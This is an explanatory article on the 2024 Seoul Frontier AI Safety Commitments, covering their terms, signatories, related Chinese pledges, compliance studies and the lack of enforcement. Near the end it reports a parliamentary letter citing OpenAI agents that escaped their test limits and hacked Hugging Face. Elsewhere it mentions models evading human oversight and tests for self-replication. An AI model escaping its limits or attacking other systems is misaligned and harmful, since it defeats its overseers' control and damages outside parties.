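# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: what they say, who signed them and whether the promises were kept

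## What the pledge is and where it came from

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by developers of advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced it on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. Sixteen companies and research institutes made the pledge at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, and four more had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each promised to publish a document on how it assesses and manages the severe risks of its most advanced models before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set beforehand.

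In the opening sentence of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK and Republic of Korea governments report that the organisations "have agreed" to the commitments. The companies make every undertaking that follows, and neither government takes on a duty. The text specifies no inspector or penalty, so checking whether the companies comply is left to whoever reads what they publish.

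The two governments described their own part a little differently. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said the two states had "secured" the commitments, while Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, credited the companies with establishing them in collaboration with the governments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed a statement, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

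### The basic terms

Suppose a fairground company wants to build the fastest roller coaster yet. Before it starts, it writes down how it will judge the dangers and what it will do about them. In AI, this document is called a safety framework. The company decides in advance what level of danger to riders would be intolerable unless reduced, and that level is the threshold. Harnesses, brakes and a minimum height for riders are mitigations, or measures that lower the risk. The risk that remains with these measures in place is the residual risk. If it stays below the threshold, the ride can open. If no mitigations can bring it below the threshold, the company keeps the ride closed, and it stops building if the half-finished structure is itself too dangerous.

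OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists mitigations for AI models, including refusals (the model declines a dangerous request), monitoring how customers use the model, and restricting access to trusted users. A footnote to the pledge allows a company to define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Most companies have chosen the first form, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine.

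The comparison fails in one respect, because a ride's designers know its top speed from the drawings, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2023) asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous power nobody had designed, such as a rocket boost. Because of this unpredictability, safety frameworks contain schedules of tests as well as limits.

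The commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models. This definition is relative, and the text has no fixed measure, such as an amount of computing power. A model that led the field in 2024 may therefore fall outside the definition a year later without having changed, and a company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model to assess. The pledge also refers to a signatory's home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, such as France for Mistral AI or China for Zhipu.ai, regardless of where people use its models.

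### The parts of the text

The pledge is about two pages long. Its opening paragraphs contain the deadline and some general undertakings. It then lists three outcomes and, under them, eight numbered commitments that describe what the companies will do to achieve those outcomes. Five of the eight commitments are about managing risk.

| Part | Commitment | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraphs | – | Publish a safety framework before the French summit; explain later changes of approach in public; follow eight existing safety practices |
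| Outcome 1: managing risk | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment |
| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them |
| | III | Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it |
| | V | Keep investing in the ability to carry out I to IV |
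| Outcome 2: accountability | VI | Adhere to I to V, with internal oversight, clear roles and sufficient resources |
| Outcome 3: transparency | VII | Inform the public about implementation, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, if they do at all |
| Footnotes | – | Definitions of frontier AI and home governments; permitted ways to define a threshold |

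The footnotes don't define "severe risk", although the pledge depends on that phrase. Each company has to say in its own framework which harms it counts as severe.

### Three forerunners

British officials presented the pledge as building on three earlier agreements. The first was the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which seven American companies made eight promises on 21 July 2023. All seven later signed the Seoul pledge. The promises range from testing models before release to marking AI-generated content, and the opening paragraphs of the Seoul text repeat them with little change.

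On 30 October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies issued the Hiroshima Process (2023) code of conduct, a voluntary code with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but the code gives no test for when a risk is substantial.

Two days later the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending countries agreed a joint declaration on AI risks. Seven leading companies had published their safety policies shortly before the summit, as a minister told the UK Parliament.

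Those policies responded to a British request. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that officials had asked companies to describe their practice in nine areas. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a method of managing risk as models grow more capable. Neither the White House list nor the Hiroshima code contains anything like it. The idea had come from outside government only a few weeks earlier.

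### How company safety frameworks began

METR, the non-profit whose comparison appears above, was in 2023 still a part of the Alignment Research Center and went by the name ARC Evals. It had been advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, and in September it set out the idea in public. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. A good policy has five components:

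- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- the protections needed to contain the risk;
- procedures for catching warning signs early;
- a planned response, including a pause, if capabilities outrun protections;
- ways for others to verify that the company does what it wrote.

METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need to stop users from extracting that help and stop thieves from taking the model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model. If the developer could not stop the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not stop the theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved. Commitment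 IV of the Seoul pledge also distinguishes between deploying a model and developing one.

The idea appealed both to people who feared AI and to people who thought the fear premature, because developers would halt if tests revealed dangerous capabilities and could carry on for as long as they revealed none. This depends on the tests, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new and might not yield reliable warnings. It also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it proposed a clause allowing a developer to continue in some such cases if it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. The Seoul text has no such clause. METR called these voluntary policies a first step and no substitute for regulation.

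Anthropic was the first major company to adopt one. The first version of its policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's own account appeared, and Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model (Anthropic 2023). It sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2, which is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine provides. Level 3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Amodei described the logic as "if-then": if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not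 deploy it or train more powerful ones until particular safeguards are in place.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) graded four kinds of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own) as low, medium, high or critical. It scored each model without safeguards and then with them, using the second score as a working measure of residual risk. A model could go on sale if safeguards brought its score down from "high" to "medium". If it still scored "high" with safeguards, OpenAI could keep developing it but not sell it. If it still scored "critical", development had to stop as well.

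Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained that the company would identify "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and run tests often enough to get warning before a model reached one. They placed the framework within the "emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase. After a warning, the company would apply a mitigation plan that weighed benefits against risks, a looser response than at the other two companies. The announcement contains no rule for stopping work, so the Seoul pledge committed Google to something the announcement had not.

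The pledge turned a practice of three companies into an expectation for sixteen. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a comment written the same day, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as a promise to make responsible scaling policies. He thought it was close to the best commitment available short of everyone adopting one specific policy, but complained that hardly anyone looked at what the existing policies contained or whether the companies were following them. Both remarks apply to the pledge, which lists the topics each policy should cover and lets each signatory set its own limits.

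### Other documents from the same week

Three other texts from Seoul have similar names or dates. Two of them, the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in AI safety science, place no obligations on companies. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted them on 21 May, the day of the pledge. The Declaration is a statement by states about international cooperation, and it says only that the leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a diplomatic term for acknowledging a document without endorsing it.

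Ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later. They planned, among other things, to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, and they gave examples that the companies' text lacks: a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. China, home to one of the original sixteen signatories, is on neither list of states.

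The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are most easily confused with the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Fourteen companies made that pledge on 22 May at the Global AI Forum, a side event of the summit, and Cisco Systems joined in August. It is also voluntary and covers safety, but it gives equal room to innovation and to spreading the benefits of AI, with promises on training, start-ups and services for vulnerable groups. It contains no thresholds, no deadline for a safety framework and no promise to halt. The companies recognised the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to work "in line with" them and other initiatives, which is far weaker than accepting the eight commitments.

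Press reports covered the two together. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) distinguished them correctly but described the earlier one as a promise not to develop AI that humans cannot control. The promise is wider than that, since it applies to any severe risk that a company cannot keep below its thresholds, including misuse by people who have the model fully under control.

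Eight companies made both pledges: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. Adobe, Cisco (which joined later), Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom made only the business pledge, so the Frontier AI Safety Commitments do not oblige them to publish a safety framework.

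## Who signed, who joined later and who stayed out

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have twenty signatories. The two host governments announced sixteen of them on 21 May 2024, and another four were on the list by 7 February 2025. Eleven of the twenty have their headquarters in the United States.

| Headquarters | Announced on 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
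| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

The best place to check whether a company has signed is the page on GOV.UK, the British government's website, where the UK and Republic of Korea governments published the pledge. Officials added the newcomers on 7 February 2025, bringing the list to twenty, and the page's update log showed no later changes as of June 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts twenty signatories. Older copies of the page can be out of date, such as the one that AGORA, a database of AI policies, took in September 2024, which has only the first sixteen names.

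The log does not record when each of the four newcomers agreed, so 7 February is only the latest possible date. MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment that day and got no reply.

The two American newcomers are Magic and Nvidia. Magic, a Californian company, is trying to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by automating research and coding. Nvidia mainly sells hardware and dominates the design of the chips that companies use to train and run AI.

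### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company in the first group. It develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and MLex names Tencent, Xiaomi and companies in the Alibaba group among its backers. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) placed it third by market share among firms that supply such models to Chinese businesses. MiniMax, also backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes models that handle more than text, as well as chatbots that play characters. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft.

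It is debatable whether any of the three made frontier models when they signed. Few companies anywhere could have met the pledge's definition, taken literally, in May 2024. Singer did call Zhipu a frontier company. But the Chinese models he identified as frontier models in January 2025, ten days before MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list, came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, none of which was a signatory. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since risen in standing. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes it among the nine leading AI developers whose safety practices it grades. So the commitments can come to apply to more of a company's work after it signs.

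All three companies began as start-ups, and the backers that MLex names are private technology groups. The companies are still closer to the state than most of their Western counterparts. Singer points to the more explicit links between government and industry in China, and all three signed domestic commitments, discussed below, that a ministry-guided alliance organised. American officials allege that leading Chinese AI firms have military ties, which Z.ai denies, according to the Future of Life Institute.

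Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has been more outspoken about the dangers than this background might suggest. In the May 2024 press release he wrote of the "crucial responsibility" of ensuring AI safety, and he later signed the October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. He was the only leader of the nine companies in the index to sign it. Even so, Z.ai has not published a safety framework, and neither have MiniMax and 01.AI, according to a paper by Zhang and colleagues.

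### The Korean and Gulf signatories

Naver runs South Korea's most popular search engine. In 2023 it launched HyperCLOVA X, a language model that is particularly strong in Korean. Samsung Electronics, which makes phones and memory chips, introduced its Gauss family of models the same year, largely for its own products and staff. Samsung has since published a safety document that covers on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories' publications. In May 2024, neither company had a general-purpose model that rivalled the leading American ones, though Naver's was arguably competitive in Korean.

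Both are private-sector companies listed on the stock market. Their only connection with the state in this matter is that their home government co-hosted the summit and announced the pledge. They and Mistral AI were the only signatories without a supporting quotation in the UK government's press release.

The two signatories from the United Arab Emirates are in Abu Dhabi, and both are much closer to the state. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute under the emirate's government, develops the Falcon series of language models. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, was among the strongest models that anyone could download at the time. By May 2024, newer models had surpassed it, and the model TII launched that month, Falcon 2, was small.

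TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, used the Seoul announcement to repeat that the institute would make its language models open source. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot recall it or monitor how they use it, so TII's mitigations have to work before release.

G42 is a technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2023 one of its companies helped develop Jais, a model for Arabic and English. Jais was a serious effort in Arabic but well short of the best models overall. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month before the summit.

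The pledge relies on home governments as an outside check. Signatories should take their home government's advice on thresholds "as appropriate" and share with it details too sensitive to publish. This check is weaker for TII than for Cohere in Canada or Mistral in France, because the government TII would consult overlaps heavily with the one that owns it.

### Who is bound after a company changes

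The pledge has no clause on mergers, successors or withdrawal. To work out who is bound, a reader therefore has to match each name on the list to an existing company and find out what that company still does. The names can be unclear. The press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind" where the pledge lists only "Google", so one signature covers the laboratory too. MiniMax signed the Chinese commitments under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology, so a reader who searched that list for "MiniMax" would wrongly conclude that it had not signed.

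Inflection AI is a harder case because most of the people who had built its models had left before it signed. The Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers in Britain, describes their move in its decision *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). On 19 March 2024, nine weeks before the Seoul announcement, Microsoft said that it had hired several Inflection employees. The regulator understood that it had hired almost the whole team, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on the board and spoke for the company in the British press release in May.

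Inflection continued to operate. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the hiring, and presented a new management team on 20 May, one day before the pledge. It kept its chatbot, Pi, and its latest model, Inflection 2.5, which it planned to offer to other businesses. Microsoft had paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. In August 2024 Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi to reduce the load on its computing hardware while it developed services for businesses.

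The CMA concluded, for the purposes of competition law, that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It reasoned that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete without the team that develops it, so the staff were the core of the business. Even without that team, Inflection still appears to be bound by the pledge, because the company exists, its name is on the list, and its new management signed knowing that the old team had left. But most of the commitments concern only frontier models, and a company that has stopped training them has little to assess. Inflection could also argue that it does not need a safety framework, though that would be harder, because every listed organisation undertook to publish one and the text makes no exception for companies without a frontier model. METR counts Inflection among those that have not published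 one. Any frontier models the former staff build at Microsoft are covered by Microsoft's own pledge.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which announced the acquisition on 2 February 2026 in a statement signed by Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing grouped xAI and the social network X in one AI unit, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. Four days later, an investor group complained to the American market regulator that the company's filing omitted the departure of xAI co-founders after the deal, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

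xAI is still listed as a signatory, but SpaceX is not. The Future of Life Institute was still treating xAI as a signatory in July 2026. That seems sensible, because the pledge should apply to the unit that builds the models, though SpaceX could argue that it never agreed to anything. The pledge is voluntary, so a court is unlikely to settle the question. The practical test is whether the AI unit keeps publishing and following xAI's safety framework. Nothing in the text would stop a group from avoiding the pledge by moving its model development to a sister company with a different name.

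### The companies that stayed out

The most important companies that haven't signed are Chinese. They include DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose cloud division makes the Qwen models. The Future of Life Institute still marked both as "Not Signed" in July 2026. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance and Moonshot haven't signed either. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in two signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax, but those companies' commitments don't cover their investors' models.

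DeepSeek was little known when the governments drew up the list. It became well known in January 2025, when it released what Singer described as one of the world's best-performing open-source models. Timing is a less likely explanation for the omission of Alibaba and Tencent, which were already among the largest technology companies in China. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he doubts that a lack of interest fully explains why only one signed.

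Apple and South Korea's LG AI Research are also not signatories, though their absence matters less. LG AI Research made only the business pledge announced a day later.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Many of the missing companies have signed a different set of commitments. On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which China's AI Industry Alliance had launched. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an English version of the text, lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary among the signatories, but not Moonshot.

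Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Chinese document and the Seoul pledge. The other fourteen signatories of the Chinese document have not signed the pledge. Its six commitments overlap with the Seoul pledge in some places and cover different subjects in others.

| Subject | Seoul pledge | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By specialist teams, before a model's release or update |
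| Transparency | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; publish a safety framework | Disclose safety measures; explain capabilities, limitations and suitable fields of use |
| Data | No specific provision | Detect tampering with training data; encrypt operational data and restrict access |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Monitor software and hardware, test defences, prepare for incidents |
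| Open source | No specific provision | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the choice, check for breaches | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No provision |

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some specific commitments are very similar and a few phrases are identical. Both documents also include a promise to use AI against the world's most pressing problems. But the Chinese text has separate commitments on data and on infrastructure, while the Seoul text has only two brief references to guarding model weights. The Chinese text also has a line on open-source releases, an area where Chinese developers are especially strong.

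The Seoul pledge is far more demanding on thresholds. A "baseline" could in principle serve as a threshold, but the Chinese companies did not undertake to say where theirs lies or what they would do if a model crossed it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to test their models, but not to stop if the tests go badly. Singer speculates that firm red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

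The Chinese arrangement seems to have stronger follow-up than one might expect. CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the data they used for evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation. The commitments are voluntary, but Singer points out that recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that ignored these commitments might later be legally required to meet them.

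A second version followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and put a little more weight on international cooperation and frontier risks. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this round. A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading, because the second round was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and because DeepSeek had disclosed that same month how it was implementing the original commitments. The claim that companies had not yet signed is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues, who report that five companies that had not signed in December signed the updated text. The claim about DeepSeek's disclosure may well be right, in which case one can infer little from its absence about whether it is keeping its earlier promise. Zhang and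 colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, without publishing the results.

### How much of the frontier the list covers

The UK government claimed in May 2024 that the sixteen companies "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was close to true for the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the sixteen had already agreed at Bletchley Park to deepen access to their future models before release, and calls that earlier group Western-centric. The Seoul list was broader and less Western-centric, with new signatories from China, the Gulf and South Korea.

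The claim was weak for China from the start. The world's second AI power had only one signatory, which was not the market leader even among firms selling to Chinese businesses. Singer called the absence of other Chinese companies "a substantial limitation". Two more joined in February 2025, but neither was among the four developers whose models had most impressed Singer the month before.

The number of signatories also overstates how much of the frontier the commitments cover, since several signatories were not at the frontier. Samsung, TII and G42 had models well behind the best ones, and Inflection had just lost the team that built its models. A better measure is the share of leading developers that signed. Of the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, seven are signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are not. The institute chose those nine itself, and a list with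 more Chinese developers would give a lower share.

Singer found that most companies making powerful generative models had signed either the pledge or the Chinese commitments. This finding holds for testing and disclosure, which both documents cover, but not for the halting promise, which only the pledge contains. If a signatory held back a model it could not make safe, Alibaba or DeepSeek could release an open-source model with the same abilities without breaking a promise in either document.

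## The opening paragraphs: a deadline, a right to change course and eight existing practices

The promise that is easiest to check comes before the numbered commitments begin.

### The deadline

The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments made the French summit the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The summit began in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the sixteen original signatories had just under nine months. Companies that already had a framework didn't need a new one, because the UK government applied the duty only to those that had not "done so already". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore claim to have met the deadline on the day they signed.

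Anyone can check whether a framework exists, when it was published and whether it deals with severe risks. But the companies also committed to showing, through their frameworks, how they "have achieved" responsible development. A framework can't show this because it is mostly a plan, and a company could publish an excellent plan on time and then ignore it.

Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined late, and it is unclear what deadline applies to them. Their names appeared on the list on a Friday, three days before the summit, with no mention of a later deadline. Read literally, the text gave them a weekend, unless they had agreed earlier. A more generous reading would give them the same 265 days as the first sixteen companies, until the end of October 2025. Nothing in the text supports a full exemption, and a company that could escape the deadline by joining late would have promised very little.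 METR lists frameworks from Magic and Nvidia, but MiniMax and 01.AI have published none, so those two are overdue on either reading.

A framework published late breaks the promise about timing, but readers can still hold the company to what it says. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice now require some signatories to publish one.

### The right to change course

The text adds that the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes may evolve because the science is still developing. The companies promise to explain any changes and their reasons in public updates.

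At a minimum, this lets a company revise its methods. For example, if it finds that a written biology exam no longer predicts whether a model could help someone in a laboratory, it can replace the exam with a better test, provided that it says so and explains why. Several supporters welcomed this flexibility in the UK government's press release, including OpenAI's Anna Makanju, who liked the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and Gillian Hadfield, who studies technology and society at the University of Toronto.

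It is less clear whether a company may drop one of the numbered promises altogether, because the words in brackets can be read in two ways. If paragraphs I to VIII are themselves the "approaches", only the three outcomes are fixed, and a company could abandon even the promise to halt as long as it gave its reasons and still claimed to manage risk effectively. If only the ways of carrying out the paragraphs may change, a company could not drop any of them.

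The grammar slightly favours the first reading, but the second makes better sense of the document as a whole. The companies say in commitment IV that they "commit" not to develop or deploy certain models, which would be a strange word for something they could cancel with a blog post. The stated ground for change is also scientific. A company that dropped a promise because a rival had overtaken it would be relying on a reason the clause doesn't mention. (Whether a company breaks the pledge by weakening its framework is a question for the discussion of the halting promise.)

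On either reading, the clause covers only paragraphs I to VIII, so it does not let signatories move the publication deadline or abandon the eight practices. An undisclosed change is also always a breach. But the clause sets no time limit for announcing changes and no standard for what counts as a reason. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter. As Pao, Brien and Quinn explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), it requires developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

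### The eight practices

The companies then "affirm their commitment" to what the text calls current best practices, which are the eight White House promises in their original order. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the promises more fully, and the Seoul text omits most of its detail.

| Practice in the Seoul pledge | What the White House text adds |
|---|---|
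| 1. Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Topics to cover: biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias |
| 2. Work toward information sharing | With companies and governments, through a shared forum, on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| 3. Invest in security for unreleased model weights, including against insiders | Limit access to staff who need it; run a programme to detect insider threats; store weights securely |
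| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes |
| 5. Help users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated | Use watermarks or records of origin; provide tools that identify the company's own output |
| 6. Publicly report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | A report for every significant new public release, with safety evaluations and results of adversarial tests |
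| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Bias, discrimination, privacy and the protection of children |
| 8. Build frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges | Climate change, cancer and cyber threats; training for students and workers |

Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had already made the White House commitments when they signed the pledge. Seven were the original White House signatories, and the other three, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023. The remaining ten included xAI, Mistral and all the Asian and Gulf signatories.

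The White House commitments of July 2023 cover only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, whereas the Seoul definition also includes models that match the most advanced ones. They were meant to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, while the Seoul text has no end date.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the missing detail matters. Google launched the model in late March 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) called this a breach of earlier promises and said the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*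 (2025). The White House text gives critics a stronger case on this practice because it asks for a report on each major release, while the Seoul text asks only for public reporting in general. Neither sets a deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still counts, although it does little for people who have already been using the model for weeks.

### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

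The most thorough study of these practices is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the American text, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed it by July 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

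The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The ten companies that also signed the Seoul pledge averaged 63%, against about 37% for the other six. This gap doesn't show that the Seoul pledge improved their behaviour. The first seven companies to sign at the White House also outscored later signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

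Security for model weights was the weakest practice, whether its average is 17% or 23%. The paper gives both figures because Palantir, a data-analysis company, scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

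These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company may guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, sometimes for good reason. A point is also weak evidence of good conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

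The study is useful but partial evidence about the Seoul pledge. It covers half the signatories and only the eight borrowed practices, and some of its indicators come from details in the White House text that the Seoul text leaves out. It contains nothing on thresholds or halting, and its evidence stops six weeks before the Paris deadline. The researchers had to argue over a quarter of their scores even with the fuller White House text, so compliance with the shorter Seoul list would probably be harder still to check. It is hard to say, for example, what a company would have to do to fail at "working toward" information sharing.

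### What happens if a company breaks its word

The pledge has no inspector, no penalty and no way for outsiders to file complaints. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several forms of AI governance, places the Seoul commitments in a group of company promises with the weakest institutional design in its sample.

In July 2025 a member of parliament asked how the British government would make sure that signatories honoured the pledge. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, was discussing frameworks with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark had given almost the same answer five days earlier to a question about Google's compliance, recorded in Parallel Parliament's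 *Google* (2025). She did not say in either answer whether any signatory had complied.

In January 2025 the government told the UK Parliament (2025) that it would build on the Seoul commitments by introducing binding requirements for the most powerful models. Nearly two years later it has no such law. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs a Commons committee on science, asked in a letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and a power to call a halt among the gaps in Britain's approach. The government now wants international agreement first, through its G20 presidency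 in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

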